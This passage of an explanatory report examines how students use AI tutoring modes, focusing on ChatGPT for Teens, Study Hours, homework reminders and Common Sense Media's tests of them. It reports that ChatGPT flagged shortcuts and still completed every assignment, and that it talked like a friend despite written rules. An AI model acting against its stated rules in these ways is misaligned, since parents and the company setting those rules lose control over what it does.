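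This is an association, and the article doesn't report its size. Professors who talk about thoughtful use may also set work that is harder to hand over to a chatbot, and students who already want to learn may be more likely to remember the advice. The randomised trial by Franco's team suggests that advice can change behaviour, though not exam results. But the survey doesn't show that professors' encouragement leads students to use a learning mode, because students can ask any assistant to explain a concept.

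The best evidence that poor questioning puts students off comes from the two biochemistry tutors. The same students used both, and resistance was 0.156 with DrMattTabolism and 0.326 with the stricter DrNucleicAlice. This difference is far larger than the one between the teaching tools and StudyChat, which makes it hard to accept Kobler and colleagues' conclusion that how a course uses a tool matters more than the tool's design.

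But DrNucleicAlice came later in the semester, when students were more tired and closer to their exams, and it covered different material. The two tutors' printed instructions are also more alike than their reputations suggest. Both tell the tutor to ask questions before giving answers, and DrNucleicAlice's tell it to explain the answer if a student is still stuck after a hint. Students refused more often with DrNucleicAlice, the stricter tutor, but they also had longer conversations with it (an average of 14.5 messages against 9.0), and their learning orientation was slightly higher.

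Nobody rated the quality of the questions that students refused to answer. In the informal tests by Perczel and colleagues, Gemini and Claude kept rephrasing a problem when the student was stuck. A student who then asked for the answer would count as resistant, even though the tutoring was at fault. To separate bad tutoring from unwilling students, researchers could have experienced teachers rate each hint without seeing the student's reply, then check whether students resisted the good hints less.

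Students' ratings provide little evidence on this question. Kobler and colleagues applied their measures to 100 conversations between ChatGPT and students on Korean university writing courses, who had rated the responses. More resistant students were only slightly less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.11, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect inverse link. With only 100 conversations, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance, but the analysis could also have missed a modest link.

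Of the four reasons, a deliberate preference for the answer is the hardest to establish. Researchers would have to find students who know about the learning mode, have time to use it and find its questions useful, but still want the answer. None of these studies identified such students. The American survey comes closest because it asked students how they use AI, but students may habitually get quick solutions for any of the four reasons. Kobler and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct account of students' motives and that seeking answers may be a rational response to the pressures students face.

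Students can want the answer and still want to learn. A beginner may need a worked example first, and a student who has finished an exercise may only want to check it. Another student may copy an answer in a compulsory course to leave time for a subject they care about. That is a deliberate choice, and a better hint is unlikely to change it. Researchers could find out how common each case is by letting students switch freely between a tutor and plain answers over a whole term, and asking them when they switch what they want the answer for.

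## Who decides when the assistant should tutor?

A student who plans on Sunday to learn some algebra may want only the answers by Tuesday night. Whether the assistant then tutors or gives answers depends on who makes that choice, and when. This table lists the arrangements from the weakest control over the student to the strongest.

| Who decides | Example | How a student can still get a plain answer |
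|---|---|---|
| The user, with a switch | Study mode in ChatGPT, Guided Learning in Gemini, the Learning skill in Claude | Leave the mode off |
| The product, with a nudge | Homework reminders in ChatGPT for Teens | Ignore the reminder |
| The user or a parent, with a schedule | Study Hours in ChatGPT for Teens | Leave study mode in that chat |
| A teacher or institution | A university that requires study mode; the Guided Learning lessons in Sierra Leone | Use a personal account or another assistant |
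| Nobody, because the mode is permanent | None known among the three companies' personal assistants | Use another assistant |

Users still usually decide, by switching a tutoring mode on or off. Langreo (2025) reported in *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT’s New Study Mode Feature* that OpenAI confirmed it had no guardrail to stop students turning study mode off when it launched in 2025. Plain answers are even more the default in Claude, because users must first install the Learning skill.

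Institutions have the strongest control in use today, but only over the accounts they manage. A student can still open a personal account at home, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't appear to offer personal accounts with a tutoring mode that the owner can't leave.

### How ChatGPT for Teens steers teenagers

OpenAI combined nudges and a schedule in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by an American non-profit that studies children and technology, describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate app or model. OpenAI turns these on for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 and anyone it predicts is under 18.

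A machine learning model makes the prediction from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day its owner is active and the topics they discuss. Predictions can change, so an adult's account may move into the teen version. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, adults can leave that version by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company.

ChatGPT's teen version does not automatically put students in study mode, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, confirmed in Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. Instead, OpenAI encourages teenagers to use that mode. The starter prompts (suggested first messages) are always about learning, and Jonas said teenagers already used such prompts heavily. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a homework reminder suggests study mode.

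Study Hours are the strongest of these measures. A teenager, or a parent with a linked account, picks the days and times when new chats start in study mode. During those hours, ChatGPT puts "@study" in front of each message. The teenager can delete it to send the message to ordinary ChatGPT, and needs to do this only once per chat.

A parent's schedule also depends on the teenager agreeing to link their accounts. The teenager can unlink them later, but the parent then gets a notification, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. Teenagers without a linked parent can set Study Hours for themselves.

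OpenAI also offers parents a stricter control, Quiet Hours, which stops a teenager from opening a chat at all, so there is no prefix to delete. Common Sense Media's testers got round it by changing the device's time zone. Still, the contrast suggests that OpenAI deliberately made Study Hours easy to leave. Its help page says that Study Hours work "without blocking access to ChatGPT".

Some early coverage made the homework reminder sound stricter than it was. The headline of TechRadar's opinion piece *Not every student has someone at home who can help*, published the day after the launch, described the reminder as "refusing to give them what they ask for". Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) was more accurate, reporting that the teen version would "steer" users towards working through schoolwork.

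### What happened when testers asked for homework

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts after the launch. For the homework tests, it used one account registered to a 13-year-old, with a linked parent, and one to a 17-year-old, without a linked parent. Testers gave each account 40 assignments, consisting of an eighth-grade problem set on Pythagoras' theorem and a high-school history writing task. They attached the file and asked ChatGPT to complete it.

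| Setting after the launch | What the testers saw | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Study mode off | A homework reminder in 91% of runs | Completed the assignment in all 80 runs |
| Study Hours on, age 13 | A "Show me the answer" option in 43% of responses | Usually tutored unless the tester chose that option |
| "@study" typed by the user, age 17 | The same option in 90% of responses | Usually tutored unless the tester chose that option |
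| Study Hours on, "@study" deleted | Ordinary ChatGPT | Completed every assignment |

ChatGPT therefore recognised the shortcut about nine times out of ten and did the homework anyway. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of the same assignments, so the version that OpenAI advertised for learning did them more often. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of such a change from that of the teen settings.

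The 80 runs behind the perfect score also appear to repeat two tasks many times. They show that ChatGPT reliably completes those tasks, but they are weaker evidence about other homework, such as a chemistry report or a poem.

Study mode itself did better. If testers did not choose "Show me the answer", ChatGPT typically worked through the problem with them, and it occasionally declined to complete an assignment even when they chose that option. The weakness was that users could easily leave study mode.

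The tests can't show whether the reminders change what teenagers do, because the testers were trying to get the homework done and no reminder was going to persuade them. Suppose 100 teenagers ask for a finished assignment and 30 accept the offer of study mode. The reminder has helped those 30 get some practice, even though ChatGPT will do the work for the other 70. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by showing it to a random half of eligible users, but it has not published such a comparison.

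A survey suggests that many teenagers want AI to give them answers. Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey from last spring, in which 70% of 13- to 17-year-olds used AI tools for homework help. Of those, 63% used AI to get answers, which is about 44% of everyone surveyed. Some of them might still accept a hint.

Brian X. Chen tried the teen version for the New York Times and reported a similar result in October 2026. In *Why my conversations with ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ made me very worried*, Chen describes asking ChatGPT for help with maths problems, chemical equations and essay prompts. The introduction to the column in The Star says that the new mode includes a study tool but "still does a user's homework". One journalist's test can't show how often this happens, but it covered subjects that Common Sense Media's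 homework tests did not.

### OpenAI's reply

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The rating is based mainly on how ChatGPT handled teenagers in crisis, so it is weak evidence about study mode. The organisation considered academic shortcutting highly likely but only moderately harmful. Tom Siegel, the executive responsible for the tests, recommended that teenagers not use the product at all, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards. A watchdog group finds most* (2026).

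OpenAI replied that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice or "expert perspectives on how AI can support teens". In particular, it said the parental controls might not have finished activating before most of the tests ended. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that parents' accounts must be linked for three hours before they can receive safety alerts, and that some, but not all, of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that.

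That could weaken the findings on alerts, but it hardly affects the homework tests. The 17-year-old's account had no linked parent, so there were no parental controls to activate. The "@study" prefix appeared on the 13-year-old's account, so Study Hours were working. A month after the assessment, Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) carried a statement from OpenAI, whose specific objection was still about parental alerts.

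Neither organisation is neutral, since Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger protection of children online and OpenAI sells the product. The OpenAI Foundation also partly funds the institute that ran the tests, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media sent OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors, and OpenAI has not publicly disputed the homework figures.

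### Two ideas of agency

OpenAI defends the "Show me the answer" button as a way to give students agency in their learning. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget that the two organisations have "fundamentally different definitions" of agency. He said a family would fire a maths tutor who offered to do a student's homework.

OpenAI uses "agency" to mean that the student makes the choice. Ugur Kale, who teaches instructional technology at Indiana University, uses the word differently when he says that handing assignments to a chatbot removes students' agency. On his view, a student who can't solve a quadratic without help has lost some control over what they can do, even if they chose to use the chatbot every time.

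Torney's comparison with a maths tutor fits Study Hours well, because a parent who sets them has asked for a tutor at those times, and the button amounts to the tutor offering to do the homework. It fits the rest of ChatGPT less well, because teenagers also use the assistant for things that don't call for a tutor, such as planning a trip or checking a fact.

OpenAI's principles support both sides. In its announcement of the teen version, OpenAI wrote that "AI should support learning, not shortcut it", and its head of education, Leah Belsky, said at the briefing for study mode's launch that learning "requires friction". But at the same briefing, a member of OpenAI's product team said the company wanted study mode to be "learner-led". These principles conflict when the learner wants a shortcut, and with the button, the learner's immediate choice prevails.

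OpenAI is stricter about emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section on users under 18. In its summary of that section, OpenAI says ChatGPT should not "encourage emotional dependence" or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also rules out romantic roleplay with teenagers, and ChatGPT refused every request for it in Common Sense Media's tests. ChatGPT still talked like a friend in other conversations, so the written rules did not fully determine its behaviour. But the refusals show that OpenAI can enforce a strict rule when it decides to, which makes the homework results look more like a choice than a technical failure.

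There are reasons to treat the two kinds of reliance differently. A 14-year-old has no good use for a romantic chatbot but has good uses for a finished solution, such as studying it as a worked example. Common Sense Media tested the reminder only on requests to complete assignments, so its 91% figure doesn't show how often the reminder appears when a student is revising honestly. If ChatGPT refused every request it flagged as a possible shortcut, each false positive would deny a student legitimate help.

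### Why someone might want a schedule

People often make plans they later find hard to keep, and they sometimes limit their own options in advance. Someone who wants to save might put money in an account that charges for early withdrawals. Study Hours let a student do something similar with homework, so the case for a schedule doesn't require anyone to believe they know better than the student.

Economists explain such behaviour with present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Let b be the later benefit of working through a problem, e the effort it takes now, and β a number between 0 and 1 by which the student multiplies later costs and benefits. Copying the answer takes no effort and brings no benefit.

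When the student plans the week on Sunday, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so β applies to both. The student wants guidance if βb − βe is above zero, which means whenever b is greater than e. On the night itself, the effort is immediate, so the student accepts guidance only if

βb − e > −k

Here k is the immediate burden of leaving study mode, such as lost time or embarrassment. With an ordinary switch, k is zero. The table uses invented values, with b = 10 and β = 0.5.

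| Evening | Effort e | Wanted on Sunday | With a switch | With a schedule, k = 2 | With a lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 4 | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |
| Tired after practice | 6 | Guidance | Answer | Guidance | Guidance |
| Homework due in an hour | 9 | Guidance | Answer | Answer | Guidance |
| Several deadlines at once | 12 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Guidance |

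A tutoring schedule that takes a little effort to leave works when a student is tired but close to keeping the plan. It fails when the homework is due in an hour. A lock that stops the student from leaving would help then, but it would also force guidance on a student with several deadlines who would have preferred the answer even when planning calmly in advance.

Deleting "@study" takes about a second, so k is close to zero for Study Hours, and in this model Study Hours work no better than the switch. The model probably understates their benefit, because a schedule also means students don't have to remember to turn on study mode each evening, and people often keep whatever setting they are given. But the schedule mainly helps students who were already willing to be tutored.

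OpenAI could make study mode harder to leave while still allowing students to leave. It might make them wait ten minutes first, or delay changes to their Study Hours until the following day. Students who set their own schedule knowing about such a rule could hardly complain that it overrode their wishes.

A schedule set by a parent needs a different justification because it holds the teenager to someone else's plan, and the parent may value the algebra more than the teenager ever will. Parents make many such decisions for a 13-year-old, but the case for doing so weakens as the child approaches 18. Common Sense Media found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated the two ages in its tests.

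Adults have the strongest claim to restrict their own future use of an assistant, but they may not be able to schedule tutoring in advance. OpenAI lists Study Hours as a feature of ChatGPT for Teens, so a 20-year-old who wants to stop copying answers apparently has to rely on the manual switch.

### What a lock would cost

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to remove "Show me the answer" whenever study mode is on, and to enforce Study Hours so that teenagers can't leave by deleting a prefix. These changes would be much narrower than a permanent tutoring mode, because they would apply only when a teenager had turned on study mode or someone had scheduled it.

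A broader lock on teenagers' accounts would depend on OpenAI's ability to tell who is a teenager. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and that the prediction model flags 80 of them along with 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people. Adults would then make up 36% of the 125 users in the locked mode. A nurse mistaken for a teenager while checking a dosage formula would have to answer guiding questions about it, or first prove her age to an outside company. The current reminders annoy a misjudged adult far less than a lock would.

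The model can also miss teenagers. Common Sense Media registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then had testers write about 1,000 prompts over seven days as young adolescents. The testers mentioned middle school and locker combinations, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. A longer test might have triggered the switch, since OpenAI says its predictions can change over time. For now, though, a teenager may be able to avoid a lock just by giving a false date of birth.

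A strict homework rule could lead some teenagers to use accounts registered to adults. They would miss some algebra practice, and they would also lose the teen version's default safeguards on sensitive content, which matter more than the rule.

Other assistants are just as easy to reach. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search details concerns* reports another Common Sense Media assessment, from July 2026, which found that the AI features in Google Search complete homework on demand. A student locked into study mode could paste the same question into a search box. No published trial has measured how many students would do this, so a small obstacle might keep many of them in study mode. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to avoid finding out, because students who leave for a rival may not come back.

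Some of these objections also apply to schedules, but less strongly. A parent who sets Study Hours from five to seven has chosen them for one child, so the schedule doesn't depend on a guess about the user's age. The child can still open Google, but may not bother if ordinary ChatGPT will be available again in an hour. A firmer version of Study Hours is therefore easier to defend than a lock on every teenager's account.

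A firmer version of Study Hours would still depend on parents. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, warned that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. They also objected that OpenAI's tools sometimes leave "developing learners" to choose between an answer and step-by-step help. If few parents link their accounts, most teenagers will still sometimes face that choice, however firm Study Hours becomes.

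Teachers have even less say over homework. OpenAI writes that educators should remain in control of AI in classrooms, and it offers schools a separate product that they manage. But it built ChatGPT for Teens for use outside the classroom, where students do their homework. A teacher who wants students to practise Pythagoras' theorem without being given the solution can't turn on study mode in the students' personal accounts. The teacher can instead ask them to solve a similar problem in class the next day, which also works for students who used another assistant.

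OpenAI could test firmer schedules before imposing them on everyone. It could randomly assign families who agree to take part to one of three versions: the present Study Hours, one that makes students wait ten minutes before leaving, and one that only a parent can turn off. Researchers could compare how often students left study mode, whether they turned to other assistants, and how they did on a later test without AI.
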